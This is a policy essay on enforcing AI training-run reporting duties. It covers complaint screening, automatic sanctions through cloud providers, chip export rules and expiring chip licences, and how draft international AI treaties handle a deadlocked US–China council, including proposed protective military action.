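That is about three and a half full-time staff, with four-fifths of their time spent on investigations. A duty to answer is therefore manageable, but investigating every complaint would take 6,000 days of work, so an agency should be allowed to reply that it has more urgent cases. However, chatbots can now write a plausible complaint in seconds. Screening alone would take 5,000 days if there were 10,000 complaints, which is about 23 full-time staff.

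Screening rules can keep that number down. The authority could start the deadline only when a referral identifies the developer, the duty and some checkable evidence. For most Proposition 65 cases, California requires a certificate of merit stating that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts. A similar certificate would suit a compute estimate, but it would be a burden for an anonymous engineer who has only a few logs, so an authority might reasonably exempt insiders.

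Some complainants file too often. The EU's data protection authorities can refuse excessive requests, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that they must show abusive intent and can't rely on the number of requests alone. The case involved an Austrian who had filed 77 complaints in about 20 months. Courts can also restrain private plaintiffs. Under the False Claims Act, according to the text on govinfo, a court can limit the role of the private plaintiff, called a relator, in a case the government has taken over if the relator's unrestricted participation would amount to harassment or unduly burden the defendant.

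Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a public register. The file may contain a developer's plans, details of its security or clues to the engineer's identity. A seal like the one in the False Claims Act protects this information while the authority reviews the evidence. A later entry in the register could give only the date, the reporting duty involved and the status of the case. That might not conceal the developer's identity, because there are so few leading developers that a journalist could often guess which one had just started a large run. The register could instead list only quarterly totals, but these put less pressure on officials than an individual overdue case does.

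An agency required to give reasons within 30 days can send everyone the same paragraph about limited resources, and under *Dumez* even a poorly explained refusal would end an action for failure to act. If courts reviewed the reasons in full, judges would be deciding how an agency should use its staff, which the Court tried to avoid in *Heckler*. A court could more easily check whether the agency had answered the particular allegation, without reviewing its priorities. The engineer would then at least know whether officials doubted the evidence or had no time to act on it. Sending more logs would help only if they doubted the evidence.

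Private action carries the greatest risk for developers, because a competitor or a hostile group could use a lawsuit to obtain their secrets. The timeline limits this risk by letting only the person who made the referral sue, and only after two authorities have failed to answer. If either authority refuses with reasons, that person cannot sue. This protects developers from weak claims, but it also lets a reluctant authority block a strong claim just by giving reasons. The False Claims Act, by contrast, lets private plaintiffs continue after the government expressly declines to take over the case. Its record of $7.86 billion suggests that officials turn down some good cases, so a legislature that distrusts its enforcer should probably accept the extra litigation.

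## Which sanctions could take effect without a fresh political decision?

A law can rely on a developer's chip supplier, cloud company or customers to impose a sanction by refusing to do business with it if it hasn't reported a training run. No official then has to decide the case. American export law already contains rules of this type, but none is known to depend on whether a developer has reported a training run.

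### When does hiding a run pay?

A developer that considers hiding a run can weigh the gain against the likely cost. In the simplest model, a penalty deters it only if:

p × q × F > G

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the run, q is the chance that an authority then acts, F is the penalty and G is the developer's gain from concealment. Take the 600 million euro fine from the earlier EU example, an even chance of detection and an authority that acts on one case in ten:

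0.5 × 0.1 × €600 million = €30 million

A developer that expected to gain 50 million euros by hiding a run would do so if the expected cost of the fine were 30 million. Doubling the fine or detecting every run would raise the expected cost to 60 million and deter the developer. But if the authority never acts, the expected cost is zero, however large the fine.

An automatic consequence, which follows a finding or a missed deadline unless somebody stops it, removes q from the product:

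0.5 × €600 million = €300 million

That is ten times the original figure, with no improvement in detection. Under real rules, the expected cost would be somewhat lower because a court or minister may block the penalty. If they blocked one in five penalties, it would be 240 million.

The model leaves out several influences on a developer's decision to hide a run. A developer caught hiding one may lose customers and staff even if no authority fines it, and it will have to deal with the same regulator over its next model. Both make concealment riskier than the formula implies. But a fine that arrives after years of litigation costs less than one due now, and a developer that thinks it is in a race may value a few months' lead more than money. Engineers also have less reason to risk their careers by reporting a run if nothing is likely to happen, so a low q probably lowers p as well.

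The table lists eight candidates for an automatic consequence. For most of them, a legislature would still have to write the trigger into law.

| Sanction | Trigger | Who applies it | Position in December 2026 | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties by default | Developer withholds notice or compute records | Regulator | EU presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Duties exist, but nobody enforces them |
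| Registration as a condition of sale | Model is missing from a public register | Business customers | Proposal | Cautious customers still refuse |
| Suspension of cloud service | Customer has no receipt for its notice | Cloud company | Possible under contracts; no reporting rule | Works if the cloud company is willing |
| Chip export conditions | Data centre withholds customer records | Chip suppliers | In force, for other purposes | Careful suppliers stop shipping |
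| Chips with expiring licences | Licence runs out | The chip's own software | Proposal | Chips stop |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Bidder has no receipt | Purchasing officials | General procurement law | Depends on each purchasing office |
| Withdrawal of insurance | False answer to the insurer | Insurer | General insurance law | Insurer can still refuse to pay |
| Liability to investors | Misleading statement | Investors, through the courts | General securities law | Investors can still sue |

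### A presumption against the silent developer

A legislature can give developers less to gain from not reporting by applying its strictest duties to any model whose developer hasn't reported. EU law partly does this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and Erben and colleagues list the developer's resulting duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and keeping the model secure. These duties apply once a model crosses the threshold, even if its developer never reports it.

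A stronger rule would presume that a model is above the threshold if its developer withholds the compute records past a deadline. The regulator would no longer have to prove how much compute was used, and an honest developer could settle the question by producing the records. But a developer that has ignored one duty may also ignore the stricter duties that apply above the threshold, and the regulator would then still have to act.

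American export rules can restrict a chip designer without a fresh official decision, because they make the factory apply a presumption. If the government hasn't approved or authorised the designer, the factory must presume that the designer's advanced chips belong to a tightly controlled category of data-centre chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule of November 2026 left factories fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A factory that ships such chips without a licence risks breaking the law, so the presumption affects the designer even if no official has looked at the chips. The equivalent for AI models would be a company that refuses to handle an unreported model.

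### Could customers refuse unregistered models?

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes having customers help enforce registration. Developers would enter their most capable models in national registers before release, with details such as the training compute and hardware. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and the authority could fine those that didn't. A public database and digital certificates, like those behind the padlock in a web browser, would make the check quick. American pharmacies already have a similar duty to verify that prescriptions for controlled drugs come from licensed practitioners.

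Lost sales could hurt a developer as much as a fine. Suppose it sells 2 billion euros of services a year to businesses, and 30 percent of those sales go elsewhere because the model is unregistered. It would lose 600 million euros a year in sales, as much as the maximum fine in the example, without any authority having to prove how much compute it used.

McKernon and colleagues argue that this arrangement needs fewer officials because it spreads enforcement across the market. They would keep fines on developers as a backup. The authority would still have to fine a careless customer now and then, or customers would stop checking. But large companies also protect themselves by contract. They would ask the developer to guarantee that its model was registered or didn't need to be, and they could sue if the guarantee was false, even if the regulator did nothing.

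The threshold is the weak point because customers would have to check only models that qualify for the register, and a developer that has understated its compute can claim that its model doesn't. Customers can't measure the compute, so they have to rely on the guarantee. Registration before release also comes too late to stop a training run, and a developer that uses a model only internally has no customers to lose.

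The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already applies the idea on a small scale by forbidding public authorities to use certain high-risk AI systems that are missing from an EU database. The rule covers particular applications rather than the general-purpose models discussed here, but a legislature could extend it.

### Cutting off computing power

A cloud company can stop a customer's training run within minutes, and cloud contracts commonly allow suspension for unlawful use. A legislature could require developers to show their cloud company the regulator's receipt for their notice before they use more than a set number of chip-hours, and require the cloud company to pause the run if they don't. This would not affect developers that own their chips.

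It would also ask the cloud company to act against its own interest. Suppose it charges 2 euros an hour for each H100. A 90-day run on 10,000 of them earns it:

10,000 × 24 × 90 × €2 = €43.2 million

If half of all violations were detected, an automatic fine on the cloud company would have to exceed 86.4 million euros to make ignoring them unprofitable. The company has more reason to ignore violations if it owns part of the developer or belongs to the same group, because it then also profits from the finished model. In those cases, an outside auditor would have to check the usage records against the receipts.

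The closest rule in force concerns Chinese customers. American law already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could apparently still rent the same chips in third countries. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule to close this route, and the rule took effect on 19 November (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

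The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation, these chips would take more than a year to reach the EU's compute threshold:

10^25 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

The rule therefore covers much smaller operations than the reporting laws do.

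A data centre that won't provide information about its customers can lose its supply of chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule then presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. On either reading, a careful supplier will hold back the chips before any official has looked at the case.

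The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered recipients if the transactions are reported. Katten says the recipients must report every month, whereas Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report. If the reports stop, the exemption presumably ends and the ordinary licence requirement applies. A government could make a similar exemption depend on proof that a data centre's customers had reported their training runs.

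Officials would still have to make decisions at several points. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that BIS will review licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which officials would have to impose. Export rules also do little to constrain an American developer that buys its chips at home.

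Restrictions that depend on an official's decision can take a long time. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, only on 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage. It says it followed proper procedure.

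### Would it help to know where the chips are?

Congress may soon direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would do this, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

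Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March committee version that gave the department up to a year to do this and let it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects on practical grounds that an operator can move chips before a predictable visit, so inspectors should come at random or at very short notice.

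On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted. It locates them to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and Nvidia has given no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers who don't comply. A seller can set such a condition without waiting for an official, but it can also decide not to enforce it against a valuable customer.

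Location data can show that a chip has left its approved country, but not whether the chip is training an unreported model. These rules would therefore help enforce a reporting duty only indirectly, by keeping a list of possible sites up to date.

A related bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, shows how much depends on what happens if Congress does not act. As introduced, it gave Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports to China by passing a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). If Congress did nothing, the Commerce Department could approve the sale. The later version would ban sales of the most advanced chips, for at least 18 months according to Eastland and permanently according to Lau and colleagues. Under that version, the ban would stay in place if Congress did nothing.

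### Chips that stop when nobody renews their licence

Chip designers could apply the same principle inside the hardware. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would allow a fixed amount of use and then require a new digital licence, which only the holder of a secret key could issue. This is called offline licensing because the operator can load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include offline licensing and four include some form of kill-switch.

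Suppose each licence lasts 30 days, and the issuer renews it only for operators that have sent their notices. A developer begins a 90-day run with fresh licences and misses its deadline on day 7. The licences expire on day 30 without any official having to act, and the chips stop with a third of the run complete.

An official could still renew every licence out of habit. The developer could also save its partly trained model and continue training on older chips, which would run without a licence unless their owner accepted new firmware. Key theft would be a worse problem. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location, and a thief with the issuer's key could renew the licence of every chip that relied on it. Governments may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign authority can switch off.

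### Public buyers, insurers and investors

A government can refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't reported. The US Clean Water Act makes this kind of exclusion partly automatic. A company convicted of certain pollution offences can't receive federal contracts for work at the site where the offence occurred until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the company has corrected the problem. No official has to decide to exclude the company, but a prosecutor must first win a conviction, and the president can grant an exemption.

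For training runs, the trigger could be simpler. Each bidder for a public contract would attach the regulator's receipt or declare that it had no reportable runs. In the United States, a false declaration might also allow a private suit under the False Claims Act, because the developer would be obtaining government money by lying. But an agency that relies on one of a few leading models will want a waiver, and the sanction would not affect a developer with no public contracts.

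An insurer has its own money at stake. If a developer conceals a large run when applying for insurance, the insurer can usually cancel the policy or refuse a claim if the run was relevant to the risk. But the insurer may discover the run only after an accident, and refusing the claim could then leave victims unpaid. Rich developers can also go without insurance unless the law requires it. A legislature could make insurance compulsory and require insurers to pay victims first, then recover the money from the developer.

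Investors can sue a company that misled them, whatever a regulator decides. In the United States, they usually need to point to a misleading statement, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* in 2024 that a pure omission doesn't breach the main rule against misleading statements to investors. A developer that hid a training run might therefore be liable if it told investors it complied with all reporting laws, but might escape liability if it never mentioned the run. Regulators could make sure there is a statement to sue over by requiring developers to confirm their compliance every year. Investors would still have to show a loss, which is difficult if the secret model made the company more valuable.

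### What should happen automatically?

Automatic penalties also hit developers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a regulator tests the compute figures for 200 models, and 5 of the figures are false. The test detects 4 of these and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 195, which is about 6. About six of the ten penalties would fall on honest developers. A disputed compute estimate is therefore a poor trigger for an automatic penalty. A missing receipt is better because both sides can check it in a minute.

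Mistakes matter less if the sanction is reversible. At the rental price assumed earlier, pausing 10,000 H100s for ten days wastes 4.8 million euros of computing time. Six mistaken pauses would cost about 29 million euros, compared with 3.6 billion for six mistaken fines of 600 million. A legislature could therefore automate the pause and leave large fines to officials. The pause should cover new training only, so that hospitals and other users don't lose a service because its developer missed a deadline.

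A short stay would let the developer correct an error first. Here is how graduated steps might work for a run on 10,000 rented H100s:

1. By the end of day 15, the developer has used 3.6 million chip-hours, just over half of what it needs to reach the EU threshold. The cloud company finds no receipt and sends a warning.
2. The developer has ten days to send its notice, show that it will stay below the threshold or appeal to an independent reviewer.
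3. On day 25, the cloud company pauses the run and saves the partly trained model, unless the reviewer has ordered otherwise.
4. The developer can resume as soon as it has a receipt. Officials decide separately whether to fine it.

The pause would come about four days before the run crossed the threshold. If the run used 100,000 chips, it would cross the threshold in three days, so the cloud company would have to ask for the receipt before training began.

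The stay has to end on a fixed date even if the reviewer has not ruled. Otherwise a slow reviewer would protect the developer just as a slow prosecutor does now. A fixed end date is harsh on a developer with a good case, which is another reason to automate only measures that can be undone.

### Who defends the rule?

An automatic rule still needs some official support, because suppliers and cloud companies obey it partly out of fear of punishment. The rule therefore depends on whether an authority would act against these companies, rather than against the developer. An occasional prosecution may be enough to keep them careful, but they have little reason to obey if the government announces that it won't enforce the rule.

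This happened to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that about eighteen months passed before BIS replaced it. The replacement also abolished a scheme for approving trusted data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

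A court could also end the new rule. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this support suggests that BIS thought it needed new legislation. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited renting computing capacity to Chinese companies since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. The House has passed the bill, and enacting it would settle most of the doubt about BIS's authority.

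Sanctions based on general law are harder to repeal. A government that abolished an AI reporting duty would probably leave insurance and securities law alone, although developers could no longer break those laws by lying about whether they had met the duty. Licensed chips would be the hardest sanction to undo, because they would still need licence renewals after the repeal. To end that requirement, the government would have to issue permanent licences or have the firmware changed.

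## What do proposed international AI agreements do when their own council is deadlocked?

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lets individual governments act when the council can't. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligent AI, drafted it in 2025. The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto the other's proposals. If a veto stopped the council from dealing with a violation, any member state could still act alone, using sabotage or military force as a last resort.

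### When does deadlock stop a training run?

The draft sets much lower thresholds than the laws compared earlier. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. They would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, including its code, data and estimated compute.

A Technical Body would receive these reports and coordinate the monitoring. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only members at first, would oversee the Technical Body. The Council would need consensus for any new measure, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

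A reported run can't lawfully begin unless the American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing, so a deadlock between them blocks the run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similar but has the opposite default. It treats a run as approved if the new agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes if it gives notice.

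Deadlock also undoes emergency changes. The head of the Technical Body can lower a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either member can therefore restore the old threshold by withholding approval.

Nobody has asked for permission for an unreported run, so withholding approval can't stop it. Instead, the Council has to agree on a response, and the accused state may be one of its two members.

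### A suspected run in the United States

Suppose an American company secretly starts a run on 1,000 H100 chips at an undeclared site, and an engineer tells the Chinese government the same day. At 40 percent utilisation, the run reaches the banned level after:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The table follows China's complaint through the draft's procedure. The steps would be the same if the United States suspected a run in China.

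| Day | Step | Can the United States block it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | China notifies the United States, the Council and the head of the Technical Body | No |
| 1.5 | The United States must acknowledge the complaint | It can miss the deadline, which triggers no fixed penalty |
| 5 | The United States must explain | It can give an incomplete or false answer |
| 5 | China asks for a challenge inspection | No |
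| No deadline | The Council approves the inspection | Yes, by withholding consent |
| Within 24 hours of approval | The inspectors enter the site | It can reject individual inspectors or break the rules and refuse entry |
| No deadline | The Council finds a violation and chooses a response | Yes, by withholding consent |

If the Council approved the inspection on day 5, inspectors could enter on day 6, more than three weeks before the run crossed the limit. Until they got in, Chinese officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But a run on 10,000 chips would cross the limit on day 3, before the American explanation was due. Scher and colleagues accept that five days may be too long.

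Once it finds a violation, the Council can order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. In the example, all of this requires American consent, and the Council's voting rules don't require a member to abstain when it is the suspect. A country outside the Council couldn't block a decision itself, but either the United States or China could block one to protect it.

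The draft models its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes what happens by default. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The draft reverses this, so one accused Council member can prevent an inspection by doing nothing. Governments have apparently never used the chemical weapons rule, which is a weakness of that model.

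The companion draft comes closer to removing the veto. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves inspections by majority vote. If all 15 vote, eight can approve an inspection, and the United States can't block it alone. The United States could still refuse to let inspectors in, but the same majority could then find that it had broken the treaty.

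Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because fewer governments have to agree to change the rules. They also expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They are probably right that neither the United States nor China would let a majority of other states send inspectors into its data centres. But the concession that might persuade both to sign also lets either country block the council's main response to that country's own violations.

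### What could China still do alone?

China could still collect evidence after an American veto, because the draft lets both countries run their own verification programmes, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence. The Technical Body must also give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. Members promise not to hide violations from each other's satellites. They also promise to offer asylum to whistleblowers, so the engineer in the example could leave the United States safely. Punishing the engineer would be a separate breach.

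None of this gives Chinese officials a right to enter the suspected site, because inspectors have standing access only to declared facilities. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, so finding the 1,000 chips there would prove a breach even if nobody could show what they were computing.

China could also use its own veto as a sanction. The draft doesn't limit the reasons for which Chinese inspectors may refuse to approve a reported American run. Transfers of chip-making equipment between members also need the Council's consensus, so either country can stop them. In both cases a refusal leaves an existing prohibition in place, so the United States has nothing to veto. The threat would matter to American companies that depend on approved runs, but less to a government that had already decided to train a much larger model in secret. The United States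 could also respond by refusing to approve Chinese runs.

### Protective actions

The draft's strongest measures are "protective actions", which include cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state can take them without asking the Council if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is breaking the agreement to build superintelligence, or is about to. The target can be another member or a country that never joined.

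The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The state taking it must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would end the attack. It can't use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it must stop once the threat is gone. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

Except in an emergency, a state should try milder measures first, such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. *Article XII* of the version in the If Anyone Builds It companion also mentions this appeal. In the example, the United States could veto any binding resolution there, as it had blocked the agreement's own Council. But both versions list the appeal only as one possible measure, and neither requires it to succeed. China could present its evidence in public, lose the vote and then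 act.

The Council reviews every protective action afterwards, but it has only two members and decides by consensus, so the state that acted can veto a finding that it went too far. The companion's larger council could reach that finding by majority.

A failure to report might be enough to start this process. The draft assumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and it doesn't clearly say whether an unreported run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is beyond those limits. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days under good conditions. At the rental price assumed earlier, this would cost:

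16 × 24 × 7.3 × €2 ≈ €5,600

The proportionality requirement should rule out an attack over a training run of this size. Still, a treaty that permits military force should state that a late report is not evidence of a secret plan to build superintelligence.

### Is the threat of force lawful, or safe?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on self-defence, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is a much more distant threat. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

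The members' promise not to describe a protective action as aggression doesn't solve this problem, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties and countries outside the agreement would not have made the promise. The companion acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way. They cite Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that a measure is politically possible, not that it will work. The 2025 strikes are weak support for such measures, because Iran later refused international inspectors access to the bombed sites, and the inspectors knew less about its uranium than before.

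False alarms are a second danger, since the state that wants to act also judges its own evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. Even a careful government will make mistakes if it acts often enough. If it attacked ten suspected sites and was 90 percent sure about each, the chance of hitting at least one innocent site would be:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

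The proposed deadlines of hours and days are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack. This seems reasonable when the suspect is a small country and both Council members want the truth. In the American example, the Council may never rule. China would then have to accept the risk or act on the evidence it had, even though a single visit might have shown that nothing was wrong at the site. An automatic right of inspection would therefore do more to prevent mistaken attacks than a shorter deadline for explanations.

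The most serious objection is that an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, whatever they had promised about retaliation. Scher and colleagues argue that governments which understood the danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that written rules would make the threat clearer, and so more likely to deter, while limiting its abuse. This is a fair defence of writing the rules down, but it doesn't show that a nuclear power would believe the threat or respond calmly if somebody carried it out.

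They also considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that openly broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving other countries far more time for diplomacy. They rejected this option because people would lose the use of today's AI, and they accept that keeping the chips shortens the warning time.

### Who acts under the other proposals?

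*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have governments ban training above an agreed amount of compute, prepare emergency plans, and settle disputes by negotiation. No council has to decide a case, so none can deadlock, but the accused government can prolong the talks until the training run is finished. If negotiations fail, the other governments can do only what their own laws and general international law already allow. This might be enough among allies who trust one another's regulators, but not between the United States and China.

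*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed standards. Members would refuse imports whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Members' own customs and export officials would apply these bans, so the organisation would not need the power to punish anyone. The threat is similar to the trade suspensions and financial gray lists described earlier.

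The effect of a deadlock over a certificate would depend on how long the certificate lasts. An accused country with a permanent certificate would keep its trade until the organisation agreed to withdraw the certificate, while one with an annual certificate would lose its trade unless the organisation agreed to renew it. Annual expiry therefore protects the system better against a divided council, although a hostile minority could use it to shut out an innocent country. Few countries could afford to ban most American or Chinese goods in any case. As the title indicates, the proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military training run.

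*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that does not need a council. It argues that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and covert tampering. If that failed, they could attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with weapons. To reduce the danger, the paper recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

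Any rival can act alone, so a veto can't protect the developer. But the rivals have to notice the project in time, and a copy of the model stored elsewhere would survive the loss of the data centre. Rivals also have no reason to risk a conflict over a run that doesn't threaten them. Deterrence might stop a bid for dominance but leave ordinary reporting duties unenforced.

| Proposal | Who decides first | If no decision comes | Who can still act |
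|---|---|---|---|
| Two-member council | The United States and China, by consensus | No inspection, finding or joint sanction | Any member, with measures up to military force |
| 15-member council | A majority of members | The same, but one state can't cause it alone | Any member, with measures up to military force |
| Compute cap | The governments in dispute, by negotiation | Talks continue | Each government, within existing law |
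| Certification | An international organisation | Depends on whether certificates expire | Customs and export officials, once certification has ended |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each rival government | Not applicable | Any rival that detects the project and accepts the risk |

### What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China are far from agreeing to any of these proposals. They held their first official talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that China tends to see American proposals for limits as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments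 nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

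On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should let the US and China exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

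Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

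These announcements include no duty to report a training run, no compute threshold, no inspections and no sanction. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the incident channel to work, both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal duty, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. For now, the US government could warn China only about incidents it learned of in some other way.

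Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still sees some value in the talks because they could help each government understand the risks and build confidence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and they suggest a similar starting point, transparency measures.

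Other treaties don't solve this problem. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries began signing in September 2024, requires members to report on the laws and policies they use to apply it, but not on individual training runs. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

If the engineer in the earlier example came forward today, China could raise the matter through the new channel once it was working. But a training run that has harmed nobody may not count as an incident, and the United States would have no duty to reply. Even a military hotline doesn't guarantee a response. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.
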